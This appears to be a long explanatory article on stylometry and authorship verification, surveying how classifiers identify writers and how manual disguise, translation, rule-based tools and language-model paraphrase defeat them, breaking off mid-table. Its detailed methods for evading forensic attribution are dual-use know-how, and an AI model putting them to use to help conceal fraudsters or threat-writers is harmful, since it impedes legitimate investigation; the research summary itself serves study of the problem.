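# Generated text that evades authorship attribution, and the dual-use question for text generators

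## How software judges who wrote a text

Stylometry measures writing style, usually to infer who wrote a text. Its best-known early use was in 1963, when Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted 70 common words to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton had written twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. Literary scholars have since applied it to Shakespeare, Poe and a detective novel that J.K. Rowling published under another name. Forensic linguists use it on ransom notes, threatening letters and contested wills.

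Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can rewrite a text so that software no longer links it to its author (obfuscation), or produce text that software attributes to somebody else (imitation). People can also disguise that a model wrote a text. These abilities are dual-use, because a whistleblower and a fraudster may want the same rewriting. Whether these methods work depends on what the software measures and which question people use it to answer.

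### Four questions

Authorship attribution means choosing the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts, or a text and a set of samples, have the same author, and a program that does this is called a verifier. A machine-text detector judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Model attribution means identifying which model, or even which version of it, wrote the text. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) treats text that a person and a model wrote together as a separate problem, which seems right, since none of these four questions has a clear answer for such text.

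In its plain form, attribution always picks a candidate from the list, even when the real author is not on it. To allow the answer "none of these", an analyst can turn any attribution problem into a series of verifications, one per candidate.

A change to a text can defeat one of these tests but not another. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, imagined a company trying to identify the employee who wrote an anonymous review. Wang took 17 writers from a research corpus, with about 6,500 words each, and trained a classifier on their most common grammatical words. The classifier ranked the true author first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. Wang then used software to translate the review into German and back. This changed only a few words and kept the meaning, but the true author fell to third place. Attribution therefore failed,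 although ranking third out of 17 still narrows the search, and a machine-text detector might well flag the translated wording.

Shuffling the words of a text doesn't change how often each word appears, so a program that only counts words gives the same answer as before, but a program that depends on word order loses the information it uses. Software can usually still identify which model wrote a shuffled text. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a classifier that picked the right one of five chat systems 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% of the time on shuffled text. A claim that some rewriting "fools the software" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the software was used to identify.

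### The evidence in a text

Most methods start from function words, such as articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. These words carry little meaning alone, and nobody can write a page on any subject without them. The other common feature is the character n-gram, a run of n consecutive characters. For example, "the quick" contains the three-character runs "the", "he " and "e q". These runs capture word endings, spacing and punctuation as well as words, and there are far more common runs than common words. Some methods also use syntax, such as counts of part-of-speech sequences.

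The program turns these counts into proportions, so that each text becomes a list of numbers, and then measures the distance between the lists. Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, applied this method to *Frankenstein*, which appeared anonymously in 1818 and which a few writers still credit to Percy Shelley. Using the 200 most frequent words, they found a distance of 0.642 between *Frankenstein* and Mary Shelley's other novels. Her father, William Godwin, was next closest at 0.840, and Percy Shelley's novels were at 0.938.

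Why should "of" and "the" give anyone away? Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, offer an explanation from cognitive linguistics. Fluent writing relies on procedural memory, the kind that stores skills and habits. When two words often occur together, the mind starts to store them as one unit, which saves effort. Which units a person stores depends on what that person has read and written, so one academic habitually produces "it is known that" and another "it is well established that". Writers choose their nouns with some care but rarely notice such sequences, and it is hard to suppress a habit that one doesn't know one has. (Writers can still disguise themselves to some degree.)

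The explanation is plausible and fits the success of methods that use grammar alone. But it is a theory about how minds work, and the evidence for it comes from texts. Nini and colleagues concede that nobody can know for certain how a given writer stores a given phrase. They also make a stronger assumption, that no two people share the same grammar, which tests on a few thousand writers can support but not prove.

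### Three kinds of verifier

Two texts by different people may look alike merely because both are business emails, so a similarity score means little without something to compare it with. In the impostors method, which Koppel and Winter introduced in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (2014), the analyst collects texts of the same general kind by other people, the impostors. The program then runs a series of rounds, typically 100. In each round it picks a random half of the features and a random set of impostors, and checks whether the questioned text is closer to one of the suspect's known texts than to any of those impostors' texts. The score is the share of rounds in which it is. A chance resemblance in a few features disappears in the rounds that omit them, so only a resemblance that runs through the whole style persists across rounds.

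On *Frankenstein*, Suddaby and Ross scored Mary Shelley at 1 and Percy at 0. Godwin scored 0.07 with character runs and 0.05 with words. For character runs, they rejected a candidate who scored below 0.38 and accepted one who scored above 0.61. Between those scores, the method gives no reliable answer.

LambdaG, which Nini and colleagues devised, uses probabilities in place of distances. The program first replaces the content words in every text with labels such as NOUN or VERB, and keeps the function words and punctuation. From the suspect's known texts it builds a grammar model: a statistical model of how likely each word or label is, given up to nine that precede it in the sentence. It then draws sentences at random from other people's writing, as many as the suspect's sample contains, and builds a reference model from them. It repeats that draw 100 times. Finally it goes through the questioned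 text and computes, for each word or label $t$ in its context $c$,

$$\lambda_G(t \mid c) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\log\frac{P(t \mid c;\, G_A)}{P(t \mid c;\, G_j)}$$

where $G_A$ is the suspect's model, $G_j$ is one of the reference models and $r$ is their number. The score of the text is the sum of these values.

Suppose that after "enough to", the suspect's model gives "be" a probability of 0.4 and the reference models give it 0.1. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, 1.39, is added to the suspect's score. A sequence that everybody uses, like "of the", has a ratio near 1 and a logarithm near 0, so it barely affects the score. Because the score is a sum of these logarithms, an analyst can colour each word by its contribution to show a court which words produced the result.

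LambdaG's inventors compared it with seven other methods on twelve collections of English texts. It came first on seven collections and second on four. Its accuracy ranged from 0.705 on news articles to 0.955 on chat logs. Half of the test pairs had the same author, so guessing would score 0.5.

The third approach drops the list of features altogether. A style embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts by one author lie close together. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained a neural network, LUAR, to produce one. At each training step they gave it 256 small collections of writing, two from each of 128 authors, in excerpts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turned each collection into 512 numbers. For a collection $i$ and its partner $j$ by the same author, training increases

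$$\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is the list of numbers scaled to length one and $\tau$ is a constant, 0.01. The fraction grows when $i$ and $j$ point in the same direction, and also when $i$ points away from the rest of the batch. Over many steps, one author's texts gather together. Nobody specifies in advance what counts as style.

Nobody can tell from LUAR's 512 numbers which writing habits produced a match, and the numbers may reflect more than the author. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested several verifiers on imitations and suspected that LUAR was partly reacting to machine-like text in general. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) lends this some support by citing work in which features learned from human authors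 also helped to separate machine text from human text. A verifier of this kind may therefore reject a generated text for a reason that has little to do with the supposed author.

### From a distance to a decision

Embeddings are usually compared by cosine distance:

$$d(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies the lists' lengths. Lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0, and lists at right angles have a distance of 1.

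An analyst needs a threshold to decide from the distance between two texts whether the same person wrote them. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) derived one for LUAR in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, using Amazon reviews of about 700 words. They formed 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same author and 2,144 pairs by different authors, and repeated this ten times. Same-author pairs were 0.197 apart on average, and different-author pairs 0.371. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups.

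This invented example uses this threshold, but with embeddings of three numbers instead of 512. Two letters known to be by one person have the embeddings (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 1), and a questioned letter has (1, 3, 2). Each vector has length √14.

| Pair | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| First known letter and second known letter | 1 − 13/14 = 0.071 |
| Questioned letter and first known letter | 1 − 10/14 = 0.286 |
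| Questioned letter and second known letter | 1 − 11/14 = 0.214 |

The questioned letter's average distance from the known letters is 0.250, which is below the threshold of 0.265, so the verdict is "same author". The verdict is fragile. If the analyst had only the first known letter, the distance would be 0.286 and the verdict would be "different authors". A threshold of 0.20 would also reverse the verdict.

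Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A false match attributes texts by two different people to one person, and a false rejection attributes two texts by the same person to different people. The counts below are illustrative, not measured. They assume that both groups of distances follow bell curves of equal width, with the averages and separation that Gupta and Ishihara report.

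| Threshold | False rejections per 100 same-author pairs | False matches per 100 different-author pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 48 | 1 |
| 0.265 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.284 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.330 | 3 | 28 |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, here 11%. It is useful for comparing verifiers, but that threshold is rarely the right one to use. A court should worry more about false matches, while a moderator looking for duplicate accounts may tolerate them if a person checks each case.

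AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen same-author pair as more similar than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a machine-text detector, the two classes are human and machine text instead of same-author and different-author pairs. LUAR's AUROC on the Amazon reviews was 0.96. A program with a high AUROC can still give wrong verdicts if its threshold is in the wrong place for a new kind of text.

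Attack success rate, the usual measure for rewriting and imitation, is the share of altered texts for which the program gives the answer the attacker wants. The rate depends on the threshold. For example, an imitation at a distance of 0.27 fails against a threshold of 0.265 but succeeds against 0.284. The rate also needs a baseline. If 7% of ordinary texts by other people already pass as the target's, a 7% success rate for imitations is no improvement.

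Forensic scientists prefer to avoid yes-or-no verdicts and report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the authors are the same than if they differ. In logarithms,

$$\log \mathrm{LR} = \log P(E \mid \text{same author}) - \log P(E \mid \text{different authors})$$

A positive log-likelihood ratio supports a single author, a negative one supports two, and one near zero supports neither. The analyst must first calibrate the raw scores on pairs of texts whose authorship is known, so that the size of the number matches the strength of the evidence. The court then multiplies its prior odds, based on everything else it has heard, by the likelihood ratio. Nini and colleagues stress that the expert should report only the ratio, because the expert doesn't know the rest of the case and isn't responsible for deciding guilt.

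If we treat the invented letter's average of 0.250 as a single distance and use the same bell curves, the likelihood ratio is only about 3. Suppose the suspect was one of 17 equally likely people. The odds that the suspect wrote the letter start at 1 to 16 and rise to roughly 1 to 5, so the suspect probably did not write it, even though the verifier returned a match.

### What goes wrong without an adversary

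Short texts are the most obvious difficulty. According to Wang, methods usually need several thousand words of reference writing per candidate and at least several hundred in the questioned text, all by one author and not heavily edited. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that LUAR's AUROC on blogs was 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 with five posts together. LambdaG also did better on longer reviews, with an accuracy of 0.765 on Yelp reviews of around 150 tokens and 0.921 on Amazon reviews of around 860, though the two collections differ in other ways as well. For attribution, the number of candidates matters too. Wang cites studies with over 90% accuracy among 50 candidates and 25% among 100,000, which is still far better than guessing.

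Genre may be the harder problem. People write differently in a chat and in a report, and that difference can obscure whatever is personal in their style. Suddaby and Ross had to leave Percy Shelley's essays out of his profile because they resembled his novels so little. The impostors method is especially sensitive to genre. Nini and colleagues cite a test on chat logs in which its accuracy was 0.92 with other chat logs as impostors, 0.74 with blogs, and 0.54, close to chance, with business emails or academic articles. LambdaG did better, but its accuracy on chat logs still fell by 0.27 when academic papers served as the reference texts.

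Despite the word "universal" in LUAR's full name, its developers, Rivera Soto and colleagues, concluded that neural authorship models are in general not universal. They measured how often the right author appeared among the top eight search results. On Amazon reviews, a model trained on Reddit comments managed 69%, against 83% for one trained on Amazon reviews. On Reddit comments, the Amazon-trained model managed only 24%, against 66% for the Reddit-trained one. They attributed Reddit's advantage as training data to its size and wide range of topics. In *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), verifiers also lost accuracy across genres, but a model trained on a mixture of genres beat models trained on the specific pair of genres being tested. Much of the genre problem may therefore come from narrow training data, which is encouraging, but this hardly helps an investigator who has only a suspect's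 work emails and an anonymous forum post.

A text's topic can also mislead attribution software. The character sequence "f th" occurs in grammatical phrases such as "of the" and "if that", but also in "grief therapy". If one author in the training data writes about grief therapy, the program can learn to recognize the subject and appear to recognize the author. Researchers try to prevent this with cross-topic tests, where the test texts deal with subjects absent from training. These tests can still go wrong when the same subject appears in both the training and test texts under different labels. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) examines this problem, called topic leakage, which makes a verifier look more robust than it is.

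In one collection built by Nini and colleagues, the two texts in each same-author pair came from different web forums, one on statistics and one on academic life, while the texts in each different-author pair came from the same forum. A program that relies on topic will therefore tend to get both kinds of pair wrong. On this collection, LUAR, further trained on ordinary text, reached an accuracy of only 0.614, while LambdaG reached 0.873.

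Content masking is the main remedy. An early version, TextDistortion, replaced every word not on a list of frequent words with asterisks. Halvani and Graner (2020) proposed POSNoise, a more selective scheme that LambdaG uses. It keeps a long list of grammatical words and phrases and replaces the rest with part-of-speech labels. "I got a new mascara that was impervious to makeup remover" becomes "I got a ADJECTIVE NOUN that was ADJECTIVE to NOUN NOUN", which hides the product but keeps the sentence pattern. POSNoise did better than TextDistortion in 34 of 42 comparisons, and it raised LambdaG's accuracy on all twelve collections, by 0.005 to 0.080. The labels seem to matter little, since replacing them with asterisks barely changed LambdaG's results.

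Masking often lowers accuracy when the texts share a subject and a genre. On news articles, LUAR's accuracy was 0.812 with the original words and 0.583 with masked text. Some of that gap presumably comes from reporters covering the same field year after year, and losing that part may not matter. But some of it may come from style, because masking removes personal word choices along with the subject matter. Nobody has a way to measure the two parts separately, and *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that completely separating style from topic may be impossible.

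## Hiding an author by hand and by rule

The errors described so far happen when writers aren't trying to mislead anyone. In obfuscation, a writer or a program changes the text to defeat attribution software. Before language models could do this, people disguised their own style or relied on dictionaries, hand-written rules and translation software. Experiments with these methods set the baseline for later ones, and some of their effects turned out to be smaller than they first looked.

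### Three requirements

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, included a task from 2016 to 2018 for programs that paraphrase a document to hide its author. The task description, *Author Masking*, requires the output to be safe (forensic analysis does not reveal the author), sound (it keeps the meaning of the original), and sensible (a reader notices nothing odd). In 2016, authorship verifiers measured safety, and the competing teams judged soundness and sensibleness on samples of each other's output.

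PAN calls these requirements orthogonal, because a program can meet any one of them without the others. For example, an unchanged text is sound and sensible but not safe, and a page copied from a stranger's novel is safe and sensible but not sound. Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017) call the requirements conflicting in *The Case for Being Average*, and in practice they are. Habits of style run through a whole text, so hiding them takes many changes, and each change can damage the meaning or the grammar. If a program makes 40 substitutions on a page and gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance of a page without mistakes is only 13%.

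*Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) cites an early estimate that 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution of the disputed *Federalist Papers* from Madison to Hamilton. This made the task look easier because the researchers changed only the numbers extracted from the papers, and did not have to find changes to the text that would keep its sentences readable.

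### Disguise by hand

People can disguise their style without software. For their 2009 paper *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Brennan and Greenstadt recruited 15 volunteers (12 according to the 2012 paper), who each supplied about 5,000 words of formal writing. The volunteers then described their neighbourhood in 500 words while trying to hide their style. They also read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and narrated their own day in his style. They had no training in stylometry and spent 30 to 40 minutes on the disguises.

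The researchers tested three attribution methods on groups of two to five candidates. One compared word lengths, letters and punctuation, and identified the author of undisguised text 95% of the time. A neural network that used nine simple measurements, such as sentence length and readability, was 78.5% accurate. The third method, which was about 92% accurate, used a writer's choice of synonyms and gave more weight to words with many alternatives. On the obfuscated passages, all three did little better than guessing. On the imitations, they identified the true author less than 5% of the time on average and attributed 68% to 91% of the passages to McCarthy.

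For the larger 2012 study, Brennan and colleagues collected 100 submissions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 that followed the instructions. Each participant supplied at least 6,500 words and wrote the same two kinds of passage. The job took about an hour and paid three dollars, plus a two-dollar bonus for careful work. The researchers reused the neural network and the synonym method, and added a standard classifier, a support vector machine, that used 557 features, including 403 function words. They tested each method on 1,000 random groups of candidates at every size from 5 to 40.

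Obfuscation reduced the accuracy of the neural network and the synonym method to chance, while the support vector machine stayed somewhat above it. Imitation hid the true author better, pushing the neural network and the support vector machine below chance. Accuracy can fall below chance because a writer who consistently departs from their own habits makes the true author a less likely answer than the others. The methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy, though the support vector machine did so only about half as often as the others.

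Participants said they had hidden their style by "dumbing down" their writing, and measurements confirmed that both kinds of disguise had shorter sentences and simpler words. This was enough to defeat the nine-feature network, which measured little else. Brennan and colleagues also noticed that the software repeatedly attributed other people's obfuscated passages to certain participants, who would then be falsely accused of writing them.

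A third condition, round-trip translation, needed no human effort. The researchers used Google Translate and Bing Translator to translate passages from the smaller, earlier collection into German, Japanese or both in turn, and then back into English. After translation through Japanese, the support vector machine's accuracy fell from 65% to 46% and the neural network's from 66% to 44%. The synonym method's accuracy, which started at 84.5%, barely changed.

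The translations also garbled complicated sentences. McCarthy's "the things you put into your head are there forever" came back from German as "the things that you are dead set on always there". A simpler sentence, "They passed through the city at noon of the day following", came back as "They crossed the city at noon the following day", which keeps the meaning but does little to hide the author. Brennan and colleagues concluded that machine translation was not a workable disguise.

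### The replication

In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) first repeated the 2012 analysis on the original texts. They rebuilt 552 of the 557 features and got almost the same accuracy as the original on undisguised writing, 82% with 40 candidates. Accuracy again dropped sharply on both kinds of disguise. They could not repeat the translation test because the translated texts no longer exist.

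The original design had two flaws that a reanalysis could not fix. Every participant hid their style while describing a neighbourhood and imitated McCarthy while narrating a day, so the effect of the disguise could not be separated from the effect of the task. More seriously, nobody wrote either passage without a disguise. The baseline was instead the classifier's accuracy on people's own essays and reports. One person's essays often share a subject, which helps the classifier. That help disappears when everybody writes about a neighbourhood, so some of the fall in accuracy would have happened without any disguise.

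Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 65 new participants, whose writing they collected in 2019. All described their neighbourhood. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to hide their style, 17 to imitate McCarthy and 21 to a control group with no further instruction. They also put the control group's essays through Google Translate, which had by then moved from statistical to neural translation. The table gives the support vector machine's accuracy.

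| Condition | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48.9% | 36.6% | 32.3% |
| Round trip through German and Japanese | 39.7% | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| Round trip through German | 38.9% | 26.5% | 23.6% |
| Round trip through Japanese | 34.8% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Imitation of McCarthy | 34.5% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| Obfuscation | 29.4% | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| Random guess | 20.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

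The disguises still had substantial effects, but smaller ones than the 2012 study reported. In the control group, which used no disguise, the classifier picked the right author from ten candidates only 37% of the time. Much of the drop in accuracy that study credited to the disguises therefore came from a change of subject and task. With ten candidates, obfuscation removed 85% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, imitation removed 57%, and translation into Japanese and back removed 49%.

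Manual obfuscation also worked better than manual imitation this time, the reverse of the earlier result. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may differ in skill, or that McCarthy's style may suit a third-person account of a day better than a description of a neighbourhood. They measured only how often the classifier identified the true author, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier figures for passages that passed as McCarthy's.

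They report that every reduction was statistically significant, but I would put little weight on that for the manual disguises.

The test compares 1,000 overlapping groups of candidates drawn from the same few dozen essays. The rates of 37% and 14% correspond to roughly eight essays out of 21 and four out of 27, so another set of volunteers could easily produce a different gap. The translation result is more reliable in one respect, because it compares the same essays before and after translation.

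Translation had also improved since 2012. Drastic changes of meaning were now rare, though "many hours of caffeine fueled cramming" became hours in which "caffeine were founded". Short sentences sometimes came back unchanged. Misspellings could also survive, as one participant's "optomistic" did after translation through German, and a habitual misspelling can identify a writer. Wang and colleagues add that a whistleblower should not send a text to an online translator, since a government or a large employer may be monitoring the traffic.

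### Rules and averages

Other researchers tried to automate the disguise by changing the features that attribution software counts. Karadzhov and colleagues reasoned that features such as sentence length and the share of function words would no longer distinguish authors if every text were close to the average. Their program measured such features in a document and compared them with averages from PAN's training texts and four public-domain books, including *War and Peace* and a manual of surgery. It then split or merged sentences, replaced words and changed punctuation to bring the document closer to those averages.

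The program was the safest entry in 2016. It lowered the scores of 44 verifiers by 0.10 to 0.16 on average, depending on the test collection, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for an entry that only substituted synonyms. But it couldn't control the size of its changes. Function words made up 0.52 of all words in the test documents, and the program was meant to bring them to the average of 0.50. It reduced them to 0.45 instead, which was further from the average than the original. A later version tracked the size of the change needed. Neither version could do much about features it didn't measure.

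A more basic problem with word substitution is that it can change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar. In the invented sentence "My boss charged the company for private flights", a thesaurus offers "accuse" and "bill" for "charge". Using "accuse" gives "My boss accused the company for private flights", which is ungrammatical and makes a different allegation. "Bill" has the right sense, but a program that doesn't adjust the ending writes "My boss bill the company for private flights". Replacing "boss" with a more general word, another common tactic, might give "My person charged the company".

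None of these versions changes "my", "the" or "for". A verifier that masks content words, as LambdaG does, would extract the same pattern from the original and the "accused" version, so the substitution ruins the sentence without hiding the author from that verifier. Multi-word paraphrases are less ambiguous and go wrong less often. *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019) presents ParChoice, which, unlike the averaging program, also corrects word endings and filters out ungrammatical candidates.

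By 2018 PAN had seven obfuscators to compare, and Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues, in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, devised a fairer measure of safety. Under the old one, a program that fooled a poor verifier on one of the only two cases it had solved earned half of the available credit. The new score is

$$\sum_{d}\sum_{v}\bigl(c(v,d)-c(v,o(d))\bigr)\cdot \mathrm{importance}(v)\cdot \mathrm{unambiguity}(d)$$

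where $d$ runs over the same-author cases and $v$ over the verifiers, $o(d)$ is the case after obfuscation, and $c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Reversing a correct verdict earns more points if the verifier is accurate and unlike the others, and if most verifiers had found the case easy. The safest program earned about 43% of the points that a perfect obfuscator would get. None of the verifiers made any allowance for obfuscation, so even this figure assumes an unsuspecting analyst.

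A human assessor graded the writing from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail) and judged whether the meaning had survived.

| Method and year | Reads naturally | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A few cautious rules (2018) | 1–2 | Passable |
| Synonyms for frequent words (2016) | 2 | Correct to passable |
| Sentence simplification (2017) | 2–3 | Incorrect |
| Bolder rules and word replacement (2018) | 3 | Passable |
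| Features moved towards the average (2016) | 4 | Incorrect |
| Autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs its input (2017) | 4 | Incorrect |
| Round-trip translation (2016) | 5 | Incorrect |

These grades come from one person's reading of three texts per program, with spot checks on others, so small differences mean little, but the broad pattern is clear. Kocher and Savoy wrote cautious rules to protect meaning and readability, and their program scored best on text quality largely because it changed so little. Sentence simplification was the safest method and its output read fairly well, but it lost meaning, as one would expect from a program that deletes remarks in brackets. Round-trip translation did worse than averaging on both safety and readability, so a method can also reduce quality without adding much safety.

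### Searching against a classifier

Fixed rules make the same kinds of change whether or not they help hide the author. Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, used an attribution classifier to choose the changes instead. Their program, Mutant-X, is a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It makes many copies of a document, replaces random words in each with words of similar meaning, and combines parts of different copies. It then scores every copy on the classifier's confidence that the true author wrote it and on how closely the text matches the original. The best copies go on to the next round, and the search stops when the classifier attributes the text to somebody else.

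Mutant-X lowered the accuracy of attribution classifiers by between 12% and 64%, and by 37% on average. Three leading PAN programs lowered it by an average of 14% in the same tests. Mutant-X also stayed closer to the original wording. It scored 0.48 to 0.55 on METEOR, a measure of overlap between two texts, while the PAN programs scored 0.32 to 0.46. METEOR was designed for judging translations, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a sentence still makes sense.

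Mutant-X's larger weakness is that it needs access to the classifier the analyst will use. Mahmood and colleagues found that its performance dropped significantly against a different one, and an anonymous employee cannot know which software the company will run. Part of the problem is that the search stops once it finds a blind spot in a single classifier, which another classifier may not share. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) describes experiments that replaced the internal classifier and let the search continue after its first success. Another option, which Wang surveys, is to drop the classifier and search for a text whose measured features are far enough from the original's, with the least loss of quality. The result then depends less on the quirks of one program, though it still depends on the choice of features.

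Potthast and colleagues suggested in 2018 that real progress would require programs to take much better account of context when they replace, add or remove a word. Language models do this. They can usually identify which sense of "charged" a sentence needs and give its replacement the right ending, and they can recast the whole sentence, including its function words. Some are small enough to run offline, so the user doesn't have to expose the text to an online translator. *JAMDEC* (2024), which presents an obfuscation method built on small language models, uses Mutant-X and the averaging program as its older baselines. Poor fluency was the easier weakness to fix, and a language model's paraphrase still has to evade a verifier that its user has never seen.

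## Hiding an author with a language model's paraphrase

A language model paraphrases a text by generating new sentences from start to finish, one word at a time, choosing each word from those that are likely at that point. The original limits what the new sentences can say, but many wordings would say it equally well, and the model's training influences which it tends to use. A writer's habits show in the same choices, such as "that" or "which", or one long sentence instead of two short ones. A paraphrase can therefore remove much of the evidence that attribution software uses, even without instructions about which features to change.

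A language model might paraphrase the earlier invented sentence, "My boss charged the company for private flights", as "The company ended up paying for flights that my manager took for personal reasons". Swapping synonyms kept the original grammatical structure, but this version has a new structure and new function words, so even a verifier that masks content words would extract a different pattern. The paraphrase keeps the facts, including one that perhaps only a few colleagues know, but its meaning has shifted slightly because it no longer states that the boss sent the company the bill.

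### How much a rewrite removes

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how a writing assistant affects attribution when its users aren't trying to hide. They used personal blogs, emails from the energy company Enron and Reuters news articles, all written before modern language models. They trained two attribution programs on each author's original writing. One was built on LUAR, the style embedding, and the other counted short runs of characters and words. They then had a small, locally run language model rewrite other texts by the same authors to be clearer and more professional.

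| Texts | Random guess | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten | Counts, original | Counts, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 authors | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% | 42.5% |
| Email, 20 authors | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 93.8% | 65.1% |
| News, 25 authors | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 91.0% | 81.0% |

Paraphrasing with either of two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, lowered LUAR's score by 52 to 61 percentage points on the blogs and emails, so the effect isn't specific to one model. It does depend on rewriting, because a conventional grammar corrector lowered the score by only 15 points on the blogs. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice made little difference, and LUAR still lost most of the signal.

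The news articles show that paraphrasing hides an author only to the extent that attribution relies on style rather than subject matter. Each Reuters journalist covers a fixed beat, and a paraphrase keeps the subject, so LUAR could still identify the journalist. Attribution from function words alone became substantially less accurate on the same articles, which means that paraphrasing had changed their style.

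Malik and Awan also pooled several messages by the same person. With 20 blog authors, LUAR identified everyone from eight original posts, but its accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off near 50%. They conclude that collecting more messages does not recover the lost identity. Pooling does not restore full accuracy, but an analyst with many rewritten posts would still be right about ten times as often as someone guessing at random, who would be right 5% of the time.

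### Free rewriting and chosen changes

An ordinary paraphrase can restate a text in other words and still preserve the author's style, as both *JAMDEC* and *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) point out. Obfuscation aims to move the text away from that style, but it doesn't have to match any other particular style. Some methods therefore control how the model rewrites the text instead of relying on its default paraphrase.

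To control the content, JAMDEC picks out the keywords of a sentence, partly by finding the words to which a language model assigns the lowest probability. A small model then writes many different sentences containing those keywords, and filters discard the candidates that change the meaning or break the grammar. If no candidate passes, JAMDEC keeps the original sentence.

A paraphrase can keep a text's keywords and still change its meaning, and the filters miss some of these failures. One test essay warned that an ex with a grudge can do "a lot of damage in a short amount of time". In JAMDEC's version, the ex is "holding his grudge against the person who caused him lot of damage", and is also "short sighted". Nearly all the important words are still there, but the ex is now the one who suffered the damage. The protection also depended on which classifier was trying to identify the author.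 On the same essays by ten authors, JAMDEC lowered one classifier's accuracy by 0.44 but raised another's by 0.03.

*StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) controls the style instead. It measures seven aspects of an author's writing, including sentence length, function words, formality and sarcasm. It then finds the aspects in which the author differs most from a group's average, and applies small add-on modules that steer a language model's rewrite towards that average. The 2016 averaging program had a similar aim, but *StyleRemix* uses a language model to do the rewriting. It also lets the user see which aspects it changed.

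Fisher and colleagues compared methods on paragraphs by 14 authors in four groups. The table gives the share of an attribution classifier's accuracy lost after rewriting, then a score out of 100 for similarity of meaning. The StyleRemix figures are for the version that applies all its chosen modules at once.

| Texts | Plain rewriting by Llama-3 70B | JAMDEC | StyleRemix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential speeches | 17%, meaning 80 | 29%, meaning 56 | 41%, meaning 77 |
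| Novels | 11%, meaning 82 | 25%, meaning 59 | 29%, meaning 76 |
| Blogs | 19%, meaning 78 | 56%, meaning 45 | 41%, meaning 74 |
| Scholarly essays | 3%, meaning 84 | 6%, meaning 61 | 9%, meaning 75 |

StyleRemix, using a model with 8 billion parameters, hid authors better than plain rewriting by a model with 70 billion, with a modest loss of meaning. JAMDEC hid authors best on the blogs, where it also had its worst score for meaning. Even after the more successful rewrites, classifiers still identified authors much more often than guessing would. The speeches are by three presidents, and the classifiers started at about 94% accuracy, so a 41% relative loss leaves roughly 55%, compared with 33% for guessing.

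Almost nothing hid who wrote the scholarly essays. One likely reason is that one person's essays in this collection, compiled by Brennan and colleagues in 2012, often share a subject, which paraphrasing keeps. Another is that language models tend to write formal, polished prose. The essays are already close to that style, so paraphrasing changes them less than it changes blog posts.

### Success rates and lost meaning

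In *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), Alperin, Leekha and colleagues tested paraphrase against a verifier built on BigBird, a neural network for long texts, which had beaten several comparable networks. They used fan fiction stories, each cut to about 250 tokens, and celebrities' tweets, joined together for each celebrity to reach at least that length. They set the verifier's threshold to the value that gives the equal error rate. They took same-author pairs that the verifier had classified correctly, paraphrased one text in each pair, and counted how often the output changed to "different authors".

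PEGASUS paraphrases sentence by sentence, while DIPPER is a larger model trained to paraphrase whole passages. The researchers also tried Mistral, a general-purpose chat model, with four instructions. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording two texts share, and BERTScore compares the words' meanings in context.

| Texts and rewriter | Success rate | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
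| Fan fiction, PEGASUS | 6% | 87.6 | 25.4 | 78.6 |
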